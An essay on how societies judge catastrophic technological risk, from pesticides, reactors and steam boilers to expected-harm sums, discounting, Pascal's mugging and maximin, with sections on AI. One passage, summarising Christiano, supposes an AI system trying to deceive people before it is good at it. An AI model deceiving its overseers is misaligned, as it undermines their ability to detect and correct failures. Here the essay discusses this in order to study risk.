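In *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) asked whether luck explained why no civilian technology had caused a catastrophe in the United States. The country had many nuclear reactors and large quantities of toxic chemicals, and critics had predicted disaster.

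Ordinary trial and error works badly when a trial exposes a whole population, when people can't reverse the damage, or when the damage takes a long time to appear. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to accumulate. There may also be too many hazards to watch. American firms were using more than 60,000 chemicals.

Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that the government had botched its job. Instead they found parts of a sensible system, though officials often applied it badly. Regulators put protections in place to limit the damage from accidents they had not foreseen. They sometimes assumed the worst, tested for dangers in advance, and chose which hazards to examine first. They also learned from their mistakes.

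Pesticides were the clearest case of learning by trial and error. Soon after farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists put a net around a tree and its bees and sprayed it as usual, and many of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers to wait to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Other lessons took much longer. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and newly planted trees struggled to survive.

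People also sometimes made mistakes after being warned. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe nervous disorders, and the agency quickly withdrew its approval. Morone and Woodhouse still concluded that consumers in the 1980s were safer from pesticides than a generation or two earlier.

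Engineers could not use trial and error with reactors, so they relied more on precautions. The accident at Three Mile Island revealed bad management, poor maintenance, operator mistakes and design faults. Even so, people living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources each year. Although the designers had not foreseen that particular accident, they had assumed that some accident might happen.

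Morone and Woodhouse thought research on recombinant DNA, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, came closest to using the whole system. In the mid-1970s, many people feared that altered bacteria would escape and start an epidemic. Biologists worked under special rules and safeguards, and thousands of experiments caused no known harm to anyone's health. By the end of the decade, most of the fear had gone. The episode is a good model of how to begin cautiously and relax as evidence comes in, although it doesn't show whether the safeguards prevented an epidemic or there was never going to be one.

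They also studied the greenhouse effect and damage to the ozone layer, where scientists monitoring the atmosphere provided the early warning. They were less confident about the greenhouse effect because it comes from central parts of people's way of life. Governments may not be able to prevent such a harm, and an early warning is much less useful if nobody is willing to act on it.

They admitted that the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected, so luck may be part of the answer to their puzzle. They also looked only at the United States. *And Grappling With Its Risks*, Lowrance's review of the book, set it beside two catastrophes outside the country, the 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people, and the explosion at Chernobyl.

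### The same argument about AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known version of this position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear, and a system may try to deceive people before it is any good at it.

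Christiano did not think this made the problem easy. In ordinary engineering, a bridge collapse forces the builders to fix the design. With AI, developers could see a small failure, disagree about whether it resembles the dangerous one, and carry on. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. The distinction seems useful because two people can agree about what researchers could learn and still disagree about whether companies would wait for them to learn it.

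Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a view closer to Wildavsky's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to find and correct problems. They proposed dealing with catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, which includes strengthening society's defences before an attack or accident as well as responding afterwards. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because society would then depend on those few and suffer more if one failed.

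Their case depends on AI spreading gradually. Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who expected much faster change. Both sides accepted that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a very strong general AI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. So the two sides disagree mainly about what will happen and when, and less about what to do if AI suddenly became that powerful.

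### A safety measure that makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that preventing small failures can be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber, four feet off the ground, who asks a bystander for chalk. The bystander is certain that the climber will fall sooner or later. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. A fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from much higher would kill her, so the bystander should refuse.

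They make the same argument about AI, which has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur.
- The more powerful people expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
- A safety measure raises the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not add the safety measure. Cappelen and his colleagues offer this as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. They don't apply it to every safety measure, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not make it more dangerous later.

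Suppose one failure is certain to happen, either early, when it would kill 10,000 people, or late, when it would kill a million. Without the safety measure, there is a 90% chance that it happens early and a 10% chance that it happens late, so the expected harm is 9,000 + 100,000, or 109,000 deaths. The measure cuts the chance of an early failure to 50%, which raises the chance of a late one to 50%. The expected harm becomes 5,000 + 500,000, or 505,000 deaths, more than four times as many as without the measure.

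If the prevented failures never come back, the chance of a late failure stays at 10% and the expected harm falls to 105,000 deaths. More generally, let *h* be the harm from an early failure and *H* the harm from a late one, and let *r* be the probability that a prevented early failure returns as a late one. Preventing the early failure saves *h* and costs *r* × *H* on average. The measure therefore reduces expected harm only if

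*r* < *h*/*H*.

In this example a late failure is a hundred times as bad as an early one, so *h*/*H* is 1% and the measure does harm whenever *r* is above 1%. The argument relies on the premise that failure is certain, which sets *r* to 1, but its conclusion can still hold if failure is far from certain.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that failure can't be put off forever. Every safety measure relies on people or devices that sometimes go wrong. Safety also has to be very precise, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger grow at about the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the more harm it will do.

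These are good reasons to expect that some risk will remain, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that fallible people can't keep halving the risk. They may be right, but developers could also avoid failure by deciding not to build anything more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

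One objection to the third premise is that it is about the first failure, while people should care about the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Somebody who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack will then be larger. They agree, but answer that the example assumes the later attacks will happen anyway, when losing the village might have alerted the town. They also concede that some measures both delay a failure and reduce its harm. For example, handles on the rock face would help the climber to go higher, but she could also grab one if she fell.

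Most defenders of trial and error can't accept the argument's conclusion, because they value small failures for what people do afterwards. Engineers who learn why a machine failed will normally change it so that it doesn't fail that way again, and that change is a safety measure. If they had to reject the change because it would delay the next failure, they would have gained nothing from the first. The argument does show that hiding small failures is dangerous. A measure that suppresses a fault's symptoms without removing the fault might leave *r* close to 1.

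### Boilers, and a failure that ends the series

Wildavsky was surely right that the steam engine would never have survived a test of trial without error. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke cites an official estimate that 233 explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. A regulator who had insisted on proof of safety would have prevented those deaths, but people would also have gone without steamboats, railways and steam-powered factories.

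Making the boilers safer took research and regulation as well as experience of explosions. For years people disagreed about the cause, and one popular theory was that water touching hot metal gave off explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to run experiments on boilers and boiler iron. The results counted against the hydrogen theory and showed that ordinary steam pressure could cause an explosion. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests and licensed engineers. Learning was still incomplete in 1865, when the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* burst on the Mississippi and more than 1,000 people died.

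This history supports trial and error only when the damage from each error is limited and people can study what went wrong. An explosion destroyed one boat and left the others running. People could question survivors and examine the wreckage, and others elsewhere had the time and money to do experiments.

If the first steamboat boiler explosion had killed everyone, no one would have been left to investigate it or pass a law. Only work done beforehand could have helped, such as experiments on small boilers that could burst without killing anyone. Engineers could have done those experiments before the first steamboat sailed if someone had thought them worth funding.

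### Small failures before large ones

The defenders' best answer is that people rarely have to learn from the irretrievable failure itself, because smaller failures usually come before large ones. This is to be expected in systems with several safeguards. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails independently in one emergency out of ten. All three fail, causing a catastrophe, in 1 emergency out of 1,000. Exactly two fail, causing a near miss, in 27 out of 1,000. The plant should therefore have about 27 near misses for every catastrophe, and the chance that a catastrophe comes before any near miss is 1 in 28, or less than 4%.

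The accident at Three Mile Island had a precursor of this kind. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. They found the open valve in time to prevent serious damage. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos warning that it could happen again, but nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, those operators made the same mistake, and much of the core melted.

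The small failure did come first, and it contained the right lesson, but this did not help because the people who understood the lesson were in different places from those who needed it. Learning from precursors turns trial and error into a form of foresight with better evidence, since somebody has to collect the precursors, work out what a worse failure would look like and change the system before it happens.

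The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one fault can disable all three, a catastrophe may happen without any near miss before it. A plant with no near misses may therefore have either very good safeguards or a fault of this kind. Some dangers may also appear only above a certain size or level of power, so a small version of the system would be safe. Whether lessons from small failures apply to the dangerous case therefore has to be argued separately for each technology. Defenders of trial and error are right that people can usually learn a great deal before a critical try, but the evidence for this comes only from failures that someone survived to record.

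## The case for weighing catastrophe by its expected harm

Jonas held that nobody may risk humanity's existence for the sake of an improvement. People who weigh catastrophes by their expected harm don't accept this limit. They treat an irretrievable failure as a harm like any other, only larger, and ask whether a project's benefits exceed its total expected harm.

Irretrievability still affects this sum, because the harm includes everything that people would otherwise have had afterwards. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explained how in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He wrote the total welfare of society as

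*W* = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρ*t*) *u*(*cₜ*) *Sₜ* d*t*

Here *u*(*cₜ*) is the wellbeing people get from what they consume at time *t*, and e^(−ρ*t*) gives less weight to later times. *Sₜ* is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards, and E is an average over possible futures, weighted by probability. A recession lowers *cₜ* for a few years, while extinction sets *Sₜ* to 0 permanently, so every later term is zero. Leigh concluded that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as scale. The same formula still covers both, so economists can compare the harm from extinction with the cost of preventing it.

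### The larger the harm, the lower the bar

On this view, the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price summed up this point in the title of a 2023 essay, "Big Bang, Low Bar".

This follows from the earlier test of whether a precaution is worth its cost. A precaution that is certain to work is worth taking when the probability of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the size of the harm. Suppose a hospital test costs £200 and a missed heart attack does harm equivalent to £2 million. The test is worthwhile for any patient whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 in 10,000, so the hospital should test many healthy people. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 1 in 100,000.

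In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) applied the principle to AI, after an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. They argued that anyone who dismisses such a risk needs good evidence that its probability is acceptably low, and that the editors could not have had any. They suggested 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

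By their own principle, the limit should be much lower. A 1-in-10-million chance of killing 150 people on an aeroplane amounts to 0.000015 expected deaths. The same chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. The probability of extinction would have to be about 2 in a million billion for the expected deaths to match the flight's.

### Posner's collider calculation

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, tried to apply the method to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. He thought people neglected these dangers partly because they had no historical record to consult. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him as saying that the lack of a record makes such events hard to take seriously.

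His most striking example was a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began smashing heavy nuclei together in 2000. Some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself. In the worst case, it would turn the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres across. Four physicists reviewed the danger in *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* and considered it firmly excluded, but Posner wanted to know the expected cost of even a very small chance of disaster.

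Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, gives Posner's inputs. The calculation goes like this:

1. The disaster would kill the 6 billion people then alive. Posner doubled this to 12 billion to allow for future people who would never live.
2. He valued each life at $50,000, which makes the total loss $600 trillion.
3. He put the probability at 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected loss is $60 million a year.
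4. The collider would run for ten years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a dollar a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today, so the expected loss is worth about $512 million.
5. Posner valued the research at $250 million a year, or about $2,133 million over the ten years. The collider cost $1,700 million. Without the disaster, the project is worth about $433 million.
6. Subtracting the expected loss leaves about −$79 million.

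Posner rounded these results to a gain of $400 million with the risk of disaster left out and a loss of $100 million with it included. On his figures, a 1-in-10-million risk was enough to make the collider a bad investment.

The result depends on step 1. If Posner had counted only people already alive, the expected loss would have been half as large and the collider would have been worth building. The table shows his calculation with other ways of counting future people. The last two rows use the physicist Adrian Kent's assumption that, without the disaster, 10 billion people at a time would live for 100 years each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years.

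| Future lives counted | Lives lost | Expected loss over ten years | Net value of collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 billion | $256 million | +$177 million |
| As many as were alive (Posner) | 12 billion | $512 million | −$79 million |
| A billion years of lives, discounted at 3% a year | 9.3 billion | $398 million | +$34 million |
| A billion years of lives, all counted equally | 100 million billion | $4.3 quadrillion | −$4.3 quadrillion |

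Counting a billion years of future people therefore adds just over half to the loss if a later life counts for 3% less each year, but multiplies the loss by about 17 million if all lives count equally. Economists discount money because people can invest it and because they expect to be richer later. Discounting lives is much harder to defend. Leigh pointed out that at 5% a year, one person alive today would count for more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now.

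People also disagree about whether lives that never begin are a loss. Leigh set out two views that the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished. On the total view, what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, so extinction destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist aren't harmed by not existing. The expected-harm method can't settle this dispute, so someone has to choose a view before calculating the expected harm.

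### How far the collider sum can be trusted

Parson agreed with Posner that all four dangers deserved more attention, but he found the collider calculation nearly useless for deciding whether to go ahead, because someone could get whichever answer they already wanted using only defensible inputs. If the research is worth only $200 million a year, the project barely breaks even without a disaster, and Posner said elsewhere in the book that the research's value might be close to zero. Using the lowest published bound on the probability of disaster cuts the expected loss from about $500 million to $10,000. A conventional value of life raises the $500 million figure 40 to 100 times.

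The $50,000 value per life is the oddest of these inputs. Posner normally used a few million dollars, but he cut this a hundredfold for probabilities below one in a million, on the grounds that people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson rejected his arguments for this, and the results are strange. Posner put the cost of an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, a quarter of humanity, at $3 quadrillion, but the cost of one that kills everybody at $600 trillion, a fifth as much.

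The probability has a different fault, because Posner took it from a range of upper bounds that physicists had calculated. The true risk could be anywhere from zero up to an upper bound, so his result is closer to the largest expected loss consistent with the evidence than to the expected loss itself.

Gary Feldman, a Harvard scientist, told The Harvard Crimson that an analysis of this kind is useful only if the risk is not zero. That is true, but the people who have to decide don't know that it is zero. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, Kapusta (2008) took the position of many physicists, that he did not believe collider experiments would end the world but could not prove that they wouldn't.

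Kapusta also noted that a lottery will eventually have a winner, but the collider might never destroy the Earth however long it runs. The small probability mostly reflects uncertainty about whether the laws of nature allow the disaster, which is a fixed fact. Posner's use of the same risk in each of the ten years therefore needs some justification.

Posner wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. Parson doubted that a calculation would decide such cases. The only obvious way to remove the risk was to give up a whole area of physics, and he thought people would decide whether to do so based on how much they valued knowledge and restraint.

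### Kent's bound on acceptable risk

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, avoided most of these inputs by counting deaths instead of dollars. One team of physicists had calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster during the collider's ten years was below 1 in 50 million, a bound they called safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive to get an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. The same calculation with another team's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gives a limit of 60,000.

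Kent then asked what people would say if the collider were certain to kill 120 members of the public. He was sure that no government would have approved it. He made two ordinary assumptions about risk: that losing many lives at once is at least as bad per life as losing one, and that a gamble is no better than getting its average result for certain. Together, these imply that a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

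To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent started with the limit British regulators set for nuclear waste sites, which was a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. That limit allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. An accident that killed all 6 billion people would have the same expected deaths if its annual probability were about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounded to 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion. He argued that an acceptable risk of killing everyone should be far below this.

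Kent then included future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives 100 years, 10¹⁷ people will live over a billion years. That is 10 million times the number alive at once, so the acceptable risk falls by the same factor, to well below 10⁻²² a year. Kent admitted that this second bound was controversial. He suggested testing it by asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. Only people who answer yes have a reason to accept the second bound.

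The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the world's population. Without that calculation, he would have needed some other way to compare a small risk to everybody with a larger risk to a few. Kent's method of multiplying the two is at least consistent with how regulators treat smaller accidents.

A better objection, which Kent partly accepted, is that his bound leaves out the benefits. Physics might lead to a discovery that saves a vast number of lives, and the chance of that, though small, may not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone using such tiny figures, because the sum then depends on which remote possibilities they remembered to include, and people can imagine remote benefits as easily as remote disasters.

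Some people involved in collider policy proposed a more lenient standard, which Kent called the asteroid test. Asteroids already pose a risk of human extinction of perhaps 1 in a billion a year, so the proponents thought a smaller artificial risk might be acceptable. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally excuse adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by saying that many more die of old age.

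Few projects could be shown to meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of a mistake in the proof would almost always be greater. Kent's practical proposals don't depend on the exact figure. He wanted people to agree on a limit before debating a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

### How much to spend on protection

The method is more reliable for asteroids, because astronomers can count them and geologists can date past impacts. Posner considered an asteroid about two kilometres wide that would kill 1.5 billion people. At $2 million per life, the loss is $3 quadrillion. Such an asteroid strikes about once in 250,000 years, so the expected loss is $12 billion a year. When he wrote, people were spending about $4 million a year to address the danger. He concluded that they should spend more, and Parson agreed.

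In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) warned that people must compare the yearly cost of protection with the yearly expected loss. A tsunami that kills 100,000 people once a century causes an expected 1,000 deaths a year, so preventing those deaths has to be worth the yearly cost of a warning system.

As with a search for failure modes, the right amount to spend also depends on how much each extra dollar reduces the risk. In Parson's two extreme cases, people should spend nothing on deflection if no device could deflect an asteroid, and very little if a cheap device could deflect every asteroid.

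Leigh reported much larger figures for AI from the economist Charles Jones. Jones started from what people pay to reduce small risks to their own lives. If somebody would pay $5,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, a country of such people should be willing to spend up to $5,000 each to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of national income each year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In his main version, the figure is above 8%. These results depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how well the spending works, and nobody knows either very well.

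Evaluating each catastrophe separately can also lead to bad decisions when several are possible. According to the American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), choosing which ones to avert is not straightforward. Suppose there are ten dangers, and people would give up 20% of their income to remove any one of them. If removing each costs 15% of their income, every project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but all ten together would cost more than people have.

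### When the expected loss has no limit

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman presented a "dismal theorem" that describes conditions under which the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. An infinite loss would justify any expense to prevent it, so comparing costs and benefits would no longer help anyone choose.

The average loss can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose the chance that an accident costs more than *x* million pounds is 1/*x*, for every *x* from 1 upwards. Half of all accidents then cost between £1 million and £2 million, a quarter cost between £2 million and £4 million, an eighth cost between £4 million and £8 million, and so on. Each band adds at least half a million pounds to the expected loss (½ × £1 million, ¼ × £2 million, ⅛ × £4 million). There are infinitely many bands, so the expected loss is infinite.

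Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly in this way. A fat-tailed distribution can have a finite average. If the chance of a cost above £*x* million were 1/*x*², the tail would still be fat, but the expected loss would be £2 million.

Weitzman's theorem is about how much people should give up today to guarantee themselves a little more to live on in the future. It has three main assumptions:

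- A catastrophe could bring people's consumption as close to zero as anyone cares to imagine.
- The less people have, the more an extra pound is worth to them, without any upper limit.
- The size of the fall in consumption, measured in successive halvings, has a fat tail.

He had a good reason for the third assumption. People have only limited evidence about how widely outcomes vary, so they can't rule out that outcomes vary much more than they have seen. Allowing for this gives their forecast a fat tail, even if someone who knew the true spread would use a thin-tailed bell curve.

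Suppose that each time consumption halves, an extra pound becomes worth four times as much. The expected value of an extra pound is finite if the chance of each further halving eventually falls by much more than a factor of four, as it does on a bell curve. With Weitzman's fat tail, each further halving eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, while the value of the pound keeps quadrupling, so the expected value is infinite.

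William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had built one of the first joint models of the economy and the climate, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If there is a limit to how much an extra pound can be worth, even to people who have almost nothing, the expected loss is finite. Without a limit, people should be willing to give up nearly everything to remove the slightest chance of extinction, but their behaviour shows that they aren't. He also thought that extreme outcomes cause serious trouble for the analysis only if society can't learn of the danger and act in time.

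Nordhaus was probably right to reject the infinity. People accept small risks of death for modest amounts of money, so they do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad, and the deaths of 8 billion people come to a very large but finite loss. Weitzman took the infinity as a sign of how much the answer depends on where an analyst cuts off the tail, not as a literal result, and analysts usually can't tell from the evidence where that should be. Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring here than it was for climate change, because people do not get to learn and act in time when a failure is irretrievable.

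### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected-value calculations can also go wrong without fat tails, as in a puzzle that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, promising to use magic to give him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in a trillion trillion that this is true. The mugger then promises a reward worth far more than a trillion trillion wallets. If Pascal chooses by expected value, he has to hand over his wallet.

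A person could oppose any technology in the same way, by describing a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs the benefits. One reply is that larger claimed harms deserve lower probabilities, since anyone can exaggerate a harm without adding evidence. Another is that someone could invent a story in which abandoning the technology causes the disaster. These replies only partly solve the problem, because the first requires the probability to always fall at least as fast as the claimed harm rises, and the second requires the two opposite stories to cancel exactly.

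Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring any probability below a certain threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) with a much lower threshold, around one in two quadrillion. People using Buffon's threshold would ignore the asteroid that strikes once in 250,000 years, at least if they consider one year at a time, while those using Monton's would still count it.

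The main objection to ignoring risks below a threshold is that which risks get ignored depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding. An engineer could list 10,000 different ways for it to explode, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, and ignore every one of them. A defender can answer that the engineer should add up the chances first, but the same problem arises across separate decisions. If a million independent projects each carry a 1-in-2-million risk of an irretrievable failure, each project's managers may ignore it, even though the chance that at least one project fails is about 39%.

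A further argument, from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, shows why it is hard to stop weighing catastrophes by expected harm below any given probability. It begins with an event that is certain to kill a million people. The first step makes the probability 1% smaller and the number of deaths ten times as large, which nearly everyone would say is worse. After about 2,300 such steps, the probability is below 1 in 10 billion and the number of deaths is unimaginably large. If every step makes things worse, that remote possibility is worse than the certain loss of a million lives.

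Anyone who rejects this conclusion must accept one of two claims. The first, which a threshold implies, is that at some step a very slight fall in probability outweighed a tenfold increase in deaths. The second is that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that it is better to accept the conclusion and follow the sum, because he thought the alternatives had even stranger consequences. For example, which of two options is better might depend on what happened in some ancient civilisation that neither option can affect.

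Wilkinson's argument is hard to refute, but most people would still refuse to hand over their wallets. It seems reasonable to doubt the premises when the conclusion is that strange. Many arguments about catastrophe don't depend on whether Wilkinson is right. Leigh cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity has a 1-in-6 chance of extinction this century. That estimate may be badly wrong, but if it is even roughly right, we can justify precautions without relying on tiny probabilities. The puzzle matters much more for a limit as small as Kent's 10⁻²².

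### What governments do

American agencies usually have to compare the costs and benefits of a major regulation before issuing it, following a White House guide called Circular A-4. In principle this is the expected-harm method. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found that agencies rarely applied it to catastrophes, and that no public assessment of a regulation had tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster caused by AI.

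The law often allows agencies to leave such risks out. Phillips-Robins noted that the Supreme Court has sometimes let them treat a small and uncertain risk of disaster as zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), for example, it let the nuclear regulator license reactors on the assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the court told judges to defer heavily to agencies about what an environmental review should cover. Judges will therefore probably be reluctant to overrule an agency that ignores an improbable disaster.

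Phillips-Robins wanted agencies to keep calculating expected harm. He answered the objection that nobody knows the probabilities with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned probabilities, whether or not they admit it. Someone can refuse to bet on whether a restaurant is safe during an epidemic, but they still have to decide whether to eat there. Because the figures for extreme risks are so uncertain, he also wanted agencies to explain their reasons in words and not rely on the numbers alone.

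In November 2023, the Biden administration issued a new Circular A-4 that lowered the standard discount rate to 2%. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed the White House budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. The higher rates give distant harms much less weight. A loss of $1 billion in 100 years counts as $138 million today at 2%, $52 million at 3% and about $1.2 million at 7%. The 2003 version does let agencies try a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

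The British Treasury includes the risk of catastrophe in its discount rate. The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, had a standard rate of 3.5%, of which 1 percentage point allowed for the chance that some upheaval would wipe out a policy's benefits or change them unpredictably. This is sensible for a road that might not be there in 50 years, but it only reduces the weight given to future benefits and leaves out the value of making a catastrophe less likely.

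Leigh gave two reasons to expect governments to spend too little on prevention. People alive now would pay for it, while most of the benefit would go to people who can't yet vote. Each country also gains from what the others spend, so each has a reason to wait.

In terrorism insurance, American officials do require figures for a disaster that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire that the government's terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers in 2024. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spread radioactive caesium downwind. Their estimates give the government a figure for the harm, but the programme did not ask them how likely such a bomb was.

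Carpenter and colleagues want to do something similar for AI, where they think analysts have not even imagined many of the possible harms. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this would add more of the possible harms to the sum. The underwriters would still have to assign probabilities to events with no record, and many critics of the expected-harm view think nobody can honestly do that.

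## The case for precaution when no probability can be given

Insurers can often work out what a disaster would cost even when they have no idea how likely it is. They then face a *decision under ignorance*, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't defend any probability for them. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls this "uncertainty" and keeps "ignorance" for cases where people can't list all the outcomes either.) Nobody can calculate expected harm without probabilities. Advocates of precaution answer that people can still compare how bad the outcomes would be, which may be enough to justify precaution against an irretrievable failure.

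### Choosing by the worst outcome

The best-known rule for these decisions is *maximin*: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Suppose a country is deciding whether to build a technology that may have a fatal flaw, and scores the outcomes like this:

| | No flaw | Fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000 |
| Don't build | 20 | 20 |

The worst result of building is −1,000 and the worst result of not building is 20, so a country that follows maximin won't build. A country that maximized expected value would build if the chance of a flaw were below about 7%, but nobody knows whether it is. Maximin also needs only a ranking of the outcomes, so nobody has to put a price on a human life the way Posner did.

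Maximin is far too cautious to be a rule for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 in the good case and 6 in the bad, and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would do so even for someone who knew that the good case had a 99% chance.

Cautious people can also disagree about which rule is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, imagined a dying lake that people might treat with iron acetate. The treatment would do some harm (−5) to animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake would be worse (−12). Scientists hold three opinions about what will happen:

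| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people do nothing, because treatment could leave them with both a dead lake and sick animals. Under minimax regret, they compare each result with the best one available in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so they treat the lake. Hansson thought maximin was the truly precautionary rule because precaution means avoiding the worst case. But it seems odd to leave a lake untreated only because the treatment might fail.

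### When the worst outcome should decide

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, tried to identify the cases where maximin is reasonable. His article *A core precautionary principle* (2006) adapts conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should use maximin when:

1. they can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is extremely insecure;
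2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

In the country's case, the rule applies only if people would be fairly content with 20 and wouldn't much mind missing 100. This is the hardest condition for a promising technology to meet. People would care a great deal about missing a cure for ageing, so Gardiner's rule wouldn't obviously forbid the contagious anti-ageing virus that Yudkowsky's engineer refused to make. Some defenders take the second condition to mean that no gain could make up for the worst outcome. The rule then covers more cases, but it rests on a moral claim much like Jonas's.

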